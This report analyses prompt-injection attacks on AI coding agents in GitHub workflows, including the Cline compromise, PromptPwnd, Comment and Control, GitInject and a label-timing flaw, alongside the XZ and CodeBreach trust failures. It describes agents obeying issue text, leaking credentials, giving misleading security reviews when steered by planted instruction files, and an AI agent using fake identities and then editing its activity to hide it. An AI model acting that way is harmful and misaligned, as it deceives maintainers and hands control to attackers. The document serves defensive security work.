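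The damage seems to have been small. Likhith warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to a machine, but Plate found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thought the incident looked more like a prank than a serious attack. Cline called the payload benign. skybrian (2026), whose *Postmortem* excerpts the company's account, objected that installing OpenClaw "doesn't seem benign to me". The objection is fair, since people who installed Cline had not agreed to run a second agent. Whoever held the token could also have published something much worse.

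### What Cline trusted

The workflow set `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`. This setting lists the accounts that can start the agent without write access, and the asterisk includes every account. Cline's choice was understandable, because most people who report bugs in a public project have no write access, and a triage agent that ignored them would have few reports to sort.

The agent's need for a shell is less clear. To sort issues, it had to read them, look at some code and perhaps post a comment or add a label. Cline also let it run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Anyone who could mislead the agent could therefore run a program on the machine where it worked.

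The workflow also pasted the title of each new issue into the prompt that Cline had written for the agent, which put a stranger's text inside the operator's own message. The prompt included the author's username but not their permission level or relation to the repository, so the agent had no information about the author's authority.

Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account. He wrote an issue title that told the agent to install a package before continuing the triage, and Claude did so in every attempt. But Isbarov and colleagues failed to get two other agents, one running Claude and one running Gemini, to post an access token when they presented the request in an issue as a security audit. Those attempts may have failed because publishing a credential is obviously suspicious, whereas coding agents routinely install packages. An agent that refuses only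 suspicious-looking requests would therefore have done little to protect Cline.

Finally, Cline misplaced its trust in a cache. GitHub Actions can store the packages one job downloads so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Workflows that run on a repository's default branch share this cache and can write to it even if their files never mention caching. Cline had limited the triage agent's GitHub token to reading code and writing to issues, but that didn't stop the workflow from writing to the cache. Cline's nightly release, an automatic test version, took packages from the same cache and had the publishing credentials. Somebody who controlled the triage machine could therefore leave altered packages in the cache, and the nightly release would run them.

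The credentials for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones. Khan explains that the two extension marketplaces, Microsoft's and OpenVSX, tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary extensions under one identity. On npm, Cline used a single package for both. The job that built nightly versions could therefore publish to every Cline user.

### Whether the issue was the way in

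Twelve days before Khan went public, an account named `glthub-actions` opened issue 8904 in Cline's repository, with a title that copied the wording of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". The issue no longer exists, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

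Khan had run his tests in a public repository, where anyone could read the test issues, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found the method there. The attacker's account name imitates that of GitHub's automation, with a lower-case L in place of the first "i". The attacker didn't need this name to start the agent, because the workflow let any account do so, but it may have made the activity look routine to a maintainer who only glanced at it.

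Several of Cline's nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the failures as a trace his own cache-tampering tool leaves when it malfunctions. He took this as evidence that somebody had tampered with the cache, but wrote that it was unclear whether they had got in through the triage workflow, which he called the most obvious path. After the unauthorised release, he added only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw.

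In the passages that skybrian quotes, Cline is similarly careful. It explains what an attacker could have done through the triage workflow and says that a third party used a compromised token, but it does not say that the third party got the token through issue 8904.

Outside analysts were less cautious. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, called the issue the confirmed point of entry. His fuller report a day later expressed "high confidence" that the owner of `glthub-actions` took the credentials and published the release. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw", and grith presents the whole sequence as fact. The Hacker News says nobody knows who was behind the release, then describes Khan's attack and adds that "this is exactly what happened". The AI Incident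 Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly", which is closer to the evidence.

Bargury's report is the only one of these with substantial new evidence, but it contains inconsistencies. He dates the theft of the credentials to 10:51 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, the minute in which the issue appeared. He also says the credentials could leave only later, when a nightly release ran, so 10:51 is not an observed time of theft. He writes that he could not recover the attacker's script, but a list later in the report marks it as recovered. Bargury investigated with Raptor, an AI tool, and these errors are a reason to check the report's conclusions against the underlying records.

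The evidence lacks a log of the triage run for issue 8904, which would show whether Claude followed the title and whether anything then wrote to the cache. Without it, the case depends on timing. Somebody tried Khan's method on the real repository, signs of cache tampering appeared three days later, and the anonymous emailer's claim about the npm token turned out to be correct. Together, these facts make the issue clearly the most likely route.

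They give less evidence about who published the release. Bargury thinks the account belonged to someone who hunts for security flaws for rewards, because it had just probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invites such attempts, and because the payload was mild. That is plausible, but whoever took the token may have passed it on, and the mild payload would fit a prankster equally well.

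### Why the token still worked

Cline says its team deleted the wrong npm token while replacing credentials after Khan's disclosure, which left the exposed one active. Nobody seriously disputes this. The post-mortem says the team then checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed none active. The exposed token did not appear on that page.

grith reports that Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. Cline's letter to Khan on 17 February contradicts this. It says that the exposed token had stayed active and that Cline revoked it only after the unauthorised release. The company also conceded that it should have looked harder when Khan passed on the warning. The anonymous email had said in plain terms that the credentials still worked, and a page with no tokens on it was weak evidence against that. If Cline still had a copy of the old token,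 it could have tried the token and seen whether npm refused it.

Sources disagree more about whether npm should have accepted the token at all. With npm's trusted publishing, a named workflow publishes a package using a short-lived credential, and npm attaches a signed record of the package's origin. grith says Cline was not using such records at the time, but Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had them, and Plate reproduces npm's data for a nightly release that has one. npm's data is better evidence than grith's summary. Plate infers that Cline had adopted trusted publishing but never disabled publishing by ordinary token, so both methods worked.

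That also weakens grith's claim that moving to short-lived credentials would by itself have prevented the attack. Cline would also have had to disable the old tokens.

### Which change would have been enough

Revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release of 17 February, no matter how the token had leaked, but it would not have prevented the theft. If the failed nightly releases show when the credentials were stolen, the thief had about a week to publish anything they liked, possibly including an update to the editor extension, which had about five million installations. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone did so, which was a matter of luck.

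The other possible fixes would have worked earlier, assuming the issue was the way in. A rule that only people with write access can start the agent would have kept issue 8904 from starting it. Isbarov and colleagues recommend a similar check, admitting only members and owners, for a workflow in which any commenter could call on Cline as an assistant. In their test, an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request got the assistant to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

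Such a check is awkward for triage, because the agent's job is to sort reports from strangers. A project can have a maintainer start each run by hand, as Video.js does with its label. An attentive maintainer would have noticed the instruction in this case, because it was in a visible title. The check would also not cover a stranger's issue that a member asks the assistant to read.

Removing the agent's shell access would have been the better single fix, because it works no matter who opens the issue. Khan advises limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. A stranger could still have tricked such an agent into applying a wrong label or posting a misleading comment, but the agent could not have installed the package. Cline would have lost very little, since sorting issues doesn't require running programs.

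A release job that didn't use the shared cache would have kept attackers from reaching the publishing credentials. Cline made this change on 9 February. On its own, it would still have let strangers run code on the triage machine and take the agent's Anthropic key, a real loss for Cline but not for its users. Separate packages and credentials for nightly versions, which Khan also recommended, would only have limited the attack to people who install those versions.

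Keeping the title out of the prompt would have helped less than it seems, because the triage agent would still have had to read it eventually, in the same stream as its instructions. Snyk advises projects never to paste such text into prompts, and compares the pasted title to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website mixes a visitor's input into a database command. But a database, unlike the agent, can receive the input separately as data.

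Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. The approval requirement gave no protection on 17 February, because someone with a token can publish directly to npm, bypassing the project's release process.

Cline could first have stopped the attack when it received Khan's private report, 27 days before issue 8904. Once Cline acted on the report, the fix took half an hour. Cline has called its slow response unacceptable and, according to grith, promised changes including a formal process for handling reports, with deadlines. Cline also added checks for replacing credentials, commissioned outside audits and moved its npm releases to short-lived credentials.

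Cline removed the triage agent and told Khan it was working on a safer design for any future one. Other projects kept using Claude Code Action, and researchers later found another flaw in it. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* compares that flaw to the Cline case.

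## Anthropic, Google and OpenAI workflows: permission checks and their gaps

Anyone could start Cline's triage agent because Cline had turned off a permission check. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which normally starts only for people with write access to the repository. OpenAI's counterpart for Codex has the same rule. Between December 2025 and August 2026, researchers still managed several times to get outsiders' instructions to agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In some cases the project had loosened the check. In others the check correctly approved the person who started the run, but the agent then read text that this person had never seen.

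### Who can start each agent by default

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks on the account that triggers a run. On issue and pull request events, the account must have write access. On every event, it must also belong to a person, unless the project's `allowed_bots` setting allows the bot. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) quotes the code for the first check, which looks up the account's permission level and accepts only "admin" or "write". This check therefore rejects a collaborator with the triage role, whom a check on author association, like Flutter's, would accept.

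Both checks apply to the account that triggers the action. When a maintainer mentions @claude under a stranger's issue, she passes both checks, and Claude reads what the stranger wrote. Anthropic's *Security* document says that the action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and other hidden text, but warns that people may find new ways around this. A project can also list the accounts whose comments Claude may read. Without such a list, Claude also receives comments from outsiders. GitHub says it withholds such comments from Copilot.

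Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user triggers them. GitHub usually attributes such a run to whoever last changed the schedule. An agent that works through the issue queue every night reads whatever strangers filed that day, and neither check applies to those strangers.

OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* has the same default for people and lets a project add accounts through `allow-users`. OpenAI seems to have tightened its rule for bots. In October 2025, the action's README described `allow-bots` as letting apps and bot accounts bypass the write-access check. OpenAI's *Security* limits the setting to trusted GitHub bots such as `github-actions[bot]`. A project has to name any other bot in a separate list, which doesn't accept the wildcard `*`.

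For Google's Gemini, the permission check may be a condition in the project's own workflow file, as it is at Flutter, and a project that writes its own file can leave it out. A GitHub rule also stops many outsiders from using the agent. Google's sample workflow starts on the `pull_request` event, and in public repositories GitHub withholds secrets from these runs when the pull request comes from a fork, so the agent doesn't get the project's Gemini key and can't call the model. Isbarov and colleagues note that Google also documents an alternative event, `pull_request_target`, with a security warning. That event makes the secrets available, so a project that uses it to review outsiders' work needs its own check on who made the request.

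### Apps that nobody had installed

Until January 2026, Anthropic's write-access check let every GitHub app through. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that it accepted any account with GitHub's bot suffix without looking up its permissions. This left a gap because anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository, even if no administrator has installed it there.

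Anthropic's workflow already checked for a human account, but only in runs that begin with a mention of @claude. Runs with a prompt written in advance, such as triage, had no such check. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic had extended the check to those runs by 16 January.

Anthropic's documentation presents that check as a way to stop bots from triggering Claude in a loop, but it also closes a security gap. Setting `allowed_bots` to an asterisk reopens the gap, because the action doesn't look up an allowed bot's permissions. The *Security* document warns that any app could then start Claude with a prompt it controls.

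RyotaK also found that Anthropic's sample triage workflow used `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, the setting that had opened Cline's agent to everyone. Anthropic called this setting risky and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission to write to issues. RyotaK objects that this permission isn't very limited, since it covers editing and deleting other people's issues, and that the workflow also holds the project's Anthropic key. Many projects had copied the sample, which would have given them the same setting.

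### PromptPwnd: an issue that posed as project guidance

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes tests by the security company Aikido. The main target was the triage agent in Google's repository for its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI. The workflow placed the title and description of each new issue in the agent's prompt. Aikido ran its test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, acting as someone who could only file an issue.

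The issue reported a broken login button and then presented further text as an addition to GEMINI.md, the file Gemini reads for a project's instructions. The agent followed this text and wrote its credentials into the issue's description, where any visitor to a public repository could have read them. In Google's workflow, those credentials included a GitHub token with write access to the code.

The agent trusted a line in an issue because it was labeled as coming from GEMINI.md. The label shows only what the issue's author wanted the agent to believe. An ordinary script could have checked whether the real file, which was in the repository, contained the line.

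Google fixed the workflow within four days, though Daelman doesn't explain what it changed. Aikido calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise such pipelines. This is slightly overstated because Aikido tested a private copy, but Google was using the workflow. Aikido also found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies.

Daelman confirms that Claude and Codex refuse users without write access unless the project changes a setting. When that setting was an asterisk for Claude, Aikido could "almost always" obtain a GitHub token, even if the project kept the issue's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. This is further reason to doubt that keeping the issue's title out of the prompt would have helped Cline much.

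Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the project also weakens `safety-strategy`, a setting that by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the machine. This looks too optimistic, because Isbarov and colleagues later obtained a GitHub token from OpenAI's sample workflow without changing that setting, though they failed with the newest model they tried.

### Comment and Control: a comment that called itself trusted

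In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he named Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping him. They worked with the access of an outside contributor, who can open pull requests and issues and write comments.

In *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, VibecodedThis identifies the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Claude leaked an API key after reading a crafted pull request title. Gemini accepted a comment whose own text labelled it as trusted content. Copilot followed the hidden text in an assigned issue, as described above.

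As in PromptPwnd, the agent in the Gemini case relied on a statement in the text to judge the text's authority. GitHub stores an author association with every comment, so the workflow could have checked the label against that record, which the commenter couldn't set. Copilot's case was different because its check on who assigned the issue had worked.

According to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of the opening of Guan's article, the attack used GitHub to carry both commands and stolen credentials. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar sites does little to stop this, because a GitHub agent needs access to GitHub.

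All three companies paid Guan for the report, but VibecodedThis reports that none published an advisory or requested a CVE number, the public identifier that security tools use to find outdated software. Projects pinned to an older version would therefore have had no automatic warning to update and get any fixes the companies made.

### Novee Security: one issue, two runs

Novee Security presented the third set of tests at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue was enough to compromise workflows in the three companies' own repositories, which were running default configurations.

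"Default configurations" probably refers to the workflows as the companies ran them, including jobs that must accept strangers' issues, which would explain the apparent conflict with the write-access rule. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says the agent's job in the Codex case was to find duplicate issues. An agent can't do that if it starts only for issues by people with write access. SC Media also reports that more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations.

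The Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* explains that an attacker could use the first run to write instructions into an AGENTS.md file. The second run, which had more privileges, would then load the file as trusted guidance. The attacker's text was clearly an outsider's in the issue, but nothing marked it as such once the first run had copied it into the file.

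OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs, so the second run no longer inherits files from the first. OpenAI's documentation also recommends running Codex as the last step of a job so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes. But if the first job passes a summary to the second, the stranger can still influence that summary, and the second agent needs to be told that.

The tests of Claude and Gemini were about what a misled agent could reach. Novee's researcher, Meged, first got code to run on the machine where Claude was working. Anthropic removed the agent's shell, but he then got secrets out through file-reading commands that Claude could run without asking, and later by encoding them in the public download counts of files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Google had tried to hide its secrets from the programs that Gemini starts, but those programs could read them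 from their parent process. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and, according to Expert Insights, redesigned the agent's whole trust model.

Each time a round of repairs to Claude closed one way out, Meged found another. This is a reason to keep valuable credentials away from any job that reads strangers' issues, as Cline eventually did with its publishing tokens.

### Text that changes after the check

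An action checks permission first and reads the issue later. Suppose a maintainer files an issue that mentions @claude. GitHub sends the event, the workflow waits for a machine, and the action confirms that she has write access before it fetches the issue. If somebody else edits the issue before the action fetches it, the agent reads the edited text even though the action checked only the maintainer's access. Khan's timing flaw in Copilot involved a similar delay, but there a stranger replaced his own text.

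An outsider can't normally edit a maintainer's issue, but RyotaK showed that Anthropic's sample triage workflow could make this possible. Anyone could start the workflow, and its token could edit issues. The workflow also published a summary of each run, where a misled agent could reveal the token. An outsider with the token could then change a maintainer's issue before a second workflow with write access to the code read it.

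The triage agent could change only issues, and the coding agent accepted instructions only from people with write access. Each workflow looks defensible alone, but the coding agent read its instructions from issues, so permission to edit issues was in effect permission to direct it. A project that reviews its workflows one at a time would probably miss this.

The remedy is to give the agent only text that existed when the workflow was triggered. The workflow can use the copy of the issue or comment that GitHub sends with the event, or it can fetch the current thread and discard anything created or edited after the trigger. Anthropic took the second approach. If an intruder edits the maintainer's issue while the job is waiting, the action ignores the issue and Claude never sees the new text. The action also discards legitimate corrections made after the trigger, but the maintainer can start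 another run.

The second approach works only if the action has the right time for the trigger. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case from August 2026 in which the time was wrong. Some projects start Claude by applying a label. The action correctly checked the permission of the person in the original event, but it took the trigger time from the most recent use of that label name in the issue's history, whoever had applied it. A collaborator with the triage role, who could not start Claude, could therefore move the cutoff forward by applying the label again and get a later comment into the maintainer's run.

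Jha tested this with the action's code, simulated GitHub responses and a local repository. The maintainer's task told Claude to copy a value from the comments into a file. The collaborator's comment contained only a value, so a prompt injection filter would have found no malicious instruction in it. Claude committed and pushed that value in all three runs in which the cutoff moved, and in none of the three control runs.

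The flaw lets the collaborator add a comment that the maintainer has no chance to see before she starts the run. The advantage is limited, because the action would have included the same comment by design if he had posted it a minute before she applied the label. The test also used a task that depended entirely on the latest comment, and many tasks would not. Anthropic nevertheless rated the flaw as high severity, and Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August.

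Jha recommends using the same event to decide who authorised the run and which text belongs to it. If the action has to search the history, it should at least require that the same person applied the label. Neither measure helps if the text changes between the maintainer reading it and starting the run. Copilot has this gap too.

### GitInject: testing on live repositories

Each test so far shows that one attack worked in one setting. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run attacks repeatedly under controlled conditions. For each run, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for the agent to finish, inspects the result and deletes the repository.

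GitInject uses live repositories because the outcome of an attack often depends on details that a simulation leaves out. For example, the standard step that downloads a project's code to the machine can leave the GitHub token in a configuration file there. GitInject was compared with three simulated benchmarks on 69 possible attacks, of which 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of those 14, and the other two missed all of them.

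The main study covers eleven attack scenarios in five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In some scenarios the attacker tries to steal credentials or list private repositories, in others to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, and in one only to run up the project's bill. Not every scenario applies to every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations. The attack succeeded in fifteen of them with at least one of the models tested, and every company's agent failed at least one serious test. They ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. But they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts.

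A stranger may not have been able to start all of these runs. The study assumes an attacker who opens a pull request from a fork. GitHub withholds secrets from such runs under the `pull_request` event, so the researchers changed the Gemini workflow's event. Yet they list the Claude and Codex pull request workflows as unmodified and triggered by `pull_request`, and both actions refuse users without write access by default. In a separate experiment, an attack worked five times from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when they tried again from an outside fork. The Claude and Codex results therefore show what the agent does once it reads a hostile pull request, but they are weaker evidence that any outsider can get it to read one under the default settings.

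### Instruction files from unmerged branches

GitInject's main finding is that a contributor can use a pull request to add or change the instruction file that an agent loads before it starts work (CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini). To review the pull request, the workflow downloads the code as it would look after merging, including the contributor's version of that file. The agent then loads it as the project's own guidance.

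In one scenario, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens. It also added an instruction file stating that a separate team handled such comparisons, so the reviewer should leave them alone. Claude wrote that the token comparisons were handled appropriately and raised only issues unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

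The researchers also tested whether it mattered if the same request appeared in a pull request's description or in an instruction file. A request to reveal the Gemini key failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md. They then had a model reword two of the Claude attacks in ten ways each. All twenty versions worked from the instruction file and none worked from the description, so the wording made little difference.

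Three of the nine models followed at least one malicious request in a pull request or issue, excluding the attack on the project's bill. Seven followed such requests in an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, complied with both. These models are no longer current (Anthropic's sample workflow now specifies Opus 5.5), and two instruction-file attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

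The agent's software misjudged the file's origin because it used the file's name as evidence of who had approved it. That inference is sound on the main branch, where someone with write access merged CLAUDE.md and so endorsed it. In an open pull request, the file has the same name but nobody has endorsed it. The contributor can therefore use it to instruct the reviewing agent how to judge their other files, even though the review is meant to help the project decide whether to accept any of them.

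Making the model more suspicious solves only part of the problem. Once the software has loaded the file as the project's guidance, the model can't tell it from one that the owner wrote. The model may still refuse a request that looks wrong in itself, as Opus 4.7 did, but many real projects have legitimate instructions to skip a category of code.

The sample workflow in OpenAI's documentation has the same problem. It downloads the merged version of a pull request, then reads Codex's prompt from a file in the downloaded copy. A contributor can apparently change Codex's review instructions by editing that file in the pull request. The write-access rule prevents outsiders from doing this, unless the project has opened the workflow to them.

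The best fix is to load the agent's instructions from the base branch, which the project has already accepted, and treat the pull request's files as material to review. Anthropic's *Security* document now recommends keeping the main folder on the base branch and putting the contributor's version in a subfolder. It also implies that Claude Code Action restores the project's configuration from the base branch, which may have closed the route that GitInject used. Even a sensible change to CLAUDE.md is then reviewed under the old rules, which is the correct behavior. Software that looks for instruction files in subfolders could still load the contributor's version, so projects should test this setup before relying on it.

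The two instruction-file attacks that worked on GitLab also succeeded every time on Hugging Face. A request in the pull request's description, which had failed on GitHub and GitLab, obtained the token in all five runs on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from the operator's instructions, but they did not inspect the agent.

### Countermeasures and their costs

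The researchers then tested several defences on the nine scenarios that use pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
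| Accept only trusted authors, by author association | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| First three defences together | 4 | 2 |
| First three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 |

Every project should take the first measure, which needs only one line in the workflow file and had no drawbacks in the tests. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the Gemini key. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that needed a shell, but not the attacks on the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer can leave something out without using a tool.

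Removing Markdown files stops the tested instruction files but hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. It also depends on a list of file types that the companies keep extending. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A Markdown filter would miss all of these. Loading guidance from the base branch would avoid much of the work of maintaining the list, but Isbarov and colleagues did not measure this defence.

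The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from authors outside the trusted list. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged, or an attack from a trusted person's stolen account. It also withholds automatic review from outside contributors, whose code a project probably most wants checked.

Preventing the agent from merging stopped none of the nine attacks in their original form. The agent could still leak a credential or write a misleading review, and a maintainer who trusted that review might merge the code herself. Blocking merges still seems worthwhile because it gives her a chance to notice the flaw, but the study did not test how often maintainers notice such flaws.

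Two attacks still worked with the first three defences in place. In one, the pull request's description was used to persuade the reviewer. In the other, the description was filled with as much text as GitHub allows, which cost the project up to $1.11 in model charges per pull request, or about $111 for a hundred. Larger projects could pay that, but a volunteer using her own API key might not want to.

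### Human approval as a different kind of service

A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider's contribution would start, an option the table does not include. Isbarov and colleagues treat approval as a different way of deploying the agent, because contributors no longer get an automatic review and must wait for a person to look first.

That is a fair reason to leave approval out of a test of fully automatic workflows. But approval can still help because the maintainer chooses which contributions reach the agent, even though her approval doesn't restrict what the agent does afterward. In the instruction-file attacks, a new CLAUDE.md would appear in the pull request's list of changed files, and a maintainer who checked that list could refuse the run. She would be less likely to notice an instruction buried in a long description.

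## People and accounts that passed as maintainers

Most of the defences described so far depend on a maintainer starting or approving the agent's run. They fail when the maintainer is hostile or when a check mistakes someone else for the maintainer. Both have happened in ordinary software projects. The XZ Utils backdoor, the CodeBreach flaw and the fake Dependabot commits of 2023 involved no AI agent, but an agent would have relied on the same records as the people and scripts that were fooled.

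### XZ Utils: a maintainer who earned the role

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. Collin merged Tan's first commit on 7 February 2022. Duo dates Tan's first XZ patch to April 2022, but the timeline lists several earlier ones.

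That April, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May and June, Kumar and a second account, Dennis Ens, pressed Collin about the slow pace and urged him to hand the project to someone else. Collin answered that he had health problems and limited time. On 29 June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably created for this purpose.

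Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October 2022, was merging changes directly by 30 December, and published a first release on 18 March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. On 23 February 2024, Tan merged the backdoor, hidden in binary test files. Version 5.6.0, released a day later, included an altered build script that put the backdoor into the finished program. On several Linux distributions, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer, found it after becoming curious about slow logins and high processor use. He reported it privately on 28 March and publicly the next day.

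By 2023, GitHub's records about Tan's account were accurate. The account belonged to the organisation and had write access, and a lookup would have confirmed both. The event sender for Tan's merges would have been Tan's own account. The project's README named Tan as one of its two maintainers. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that Tan's account also created and signed the backdoored releases, so the signatures were genuine too. GitHub had never verified that "Jia Tan" was anyone's real name, and it may not be.

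The timeline casts doubt on only one record, a commit of 28 February 2024 that disabled a security feature through a small typo and lists Collin as the committer. Somebody could have forged his name, but according to the timeline, he more likely missed the typo. If so, a second maintainer let a sabotaged change through.

An agent working for XZ would therefore have been right, under any rule about identity, to accept tasks from Tan. But it could still have treated some tasks as too sensitive for one person to authorise. In July 2023, for example, Tan turned off a feature in the builds that an automated service used to look for bugs, citing a technical conflict. The backdoor later relied on that feature. The change may have been innocent in itself, and an agent could hardly have guessed the plan, but the agent could have asked for a second maintainer's approval before reducing what the tests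 covered. This wouldn't have stopped everything, since another unknown account, Hans Jansen, had contributed the feature about two weeks earlier, and Collin himself had reworked part of it.

A check on the release would have been more likely to expose the altered build script, which was in the published archive but not in the repository. Such archives normally contain extra generated files, so finding one more would have proved little, but comparing the script with its usual version would have revealed the change. After the discovery, Arch Linux switched to building the package from the repository. An agent that packages other people's software could do the same by default.

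The last stage of the attack went through ordinary bug trackers. On 25 March 2024 Hans Jansen asked Debian to update to the newest version of XZ, and several unknown accounts supported him. Debian updated two days later. Tan then filed a similar request with Ubuntu. Tan had authority over XZ but not over Ubuntu, and Jansen had no authority over any of these projects. To a triage agent, the Debian request would have looked like a routine update that several users wanted. Support from strangers can show demand for an update, but no number of them can endorse it on the project's behalf.

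An AI agent can now apply this kind of pressure without several people or several months. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents with internet access attempting a simulated hacking challenge in July 2026. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and created fake identities to press for approval. According to the AISI text that Willison quotes, one of these was a second account that posed as another user and endorsed the pull request. A human maintainer refused to approve it.

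In this incident, the impostor was an AI agent. All the unsanctioned activity that AISI found took place within four days. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone who read only the edited text would have missed the reason for the challenge.

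### CodeBreach: a match on part of an account number

CodeBuild, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, builds and tests code when somebody opens a pull request. A project can restrict this to a list of trusted GitHub account numbers. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published on 15 January 2026, reports that the lists for four AWS repositories were search patterns that accepted any account number containing a trusted one.

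In an invented example, a project trusts only the maintainer with account number 481516:

| Account number | Holder | Partial match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481516 | The maintainer | Accepted | Accepted |
| 224481516 | A stranger | Accepted | Refused |
| 224481517 | Another stranger | Refused | Refused |

GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence, so early accounts have short numbers. Wiz estimated that GitHub issues about 200,000 new numbers a day. At that rate, a number ending in six particular digits comes up about every five days, which agrees with Wiz's own estimate, and one ending in seven particular digits comes up about every fifty days. The four projects trusted accounts with six- or seven-digit numbers, so an attacker would not have had to wait long.

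Wiz created an app and obtained a matching number for its bot account. From that account it opened a pull request that fixed a real bug and added a dependency. The build ran the dependency's code, which gave Wiz the credentials of an automation account with full control of the AWS software kit for JavaScript. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud services, uses that kit. Wiz made its own account an administrator of the repository, then stopped and reported the flaw on 25 August 2025.

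AWS corrected the patterns and revoked the token two days later. Its bulletin, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), confirms that the flaw affected four repositories and attributes it to the projects' settings, not to CodeBuild itself. AWS also searched its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw. Wiz took over only one repository, though it had shown that it could obtain a suitable number for each of the four.

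A script can easily make the same mistake with GitHub's author associations. If it searches the label for CONTRIBUTOR, it will also match FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR and accept people who have never had a change merged. Anthropic's action made a related error when it trusted every account whose name ended in "[bot]". The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated those flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid a $4,800 bounty.

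This is the easiest of the cases here to prevent. An exact comparison would have blocked Wiz's account, and so would a permission check, since the account had no write access. But an agent told only that the sender "passed the filter" can't detect the error. It would have to look up the account itself or get the exact account and permission level from the workflow. Reading the pull request might not have helped much, because the bug fix was real.

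AWS has since added an option that holds a build until someone approves the pull request in a comment. This replaces a standing list with approval of a single change. It still depends on an exact check of who wrote the comment.

### Commits in Dependabot's name

Between 8 and 11 July 2023, somebody added malicious commits to hundreds of GitHub repositories, most belonging to Indonesian users. Checkmarx's *Surprise* explains that the commits carried the name of GitHub's Dependabot. The commits added a workflow that sent out each project's secrets, and changed its JavaScript files so websites using them would steal visitors' passwords. Checkmarx noticed the commits on 24 July, and The Hacker News (2023) reported its findings in September.

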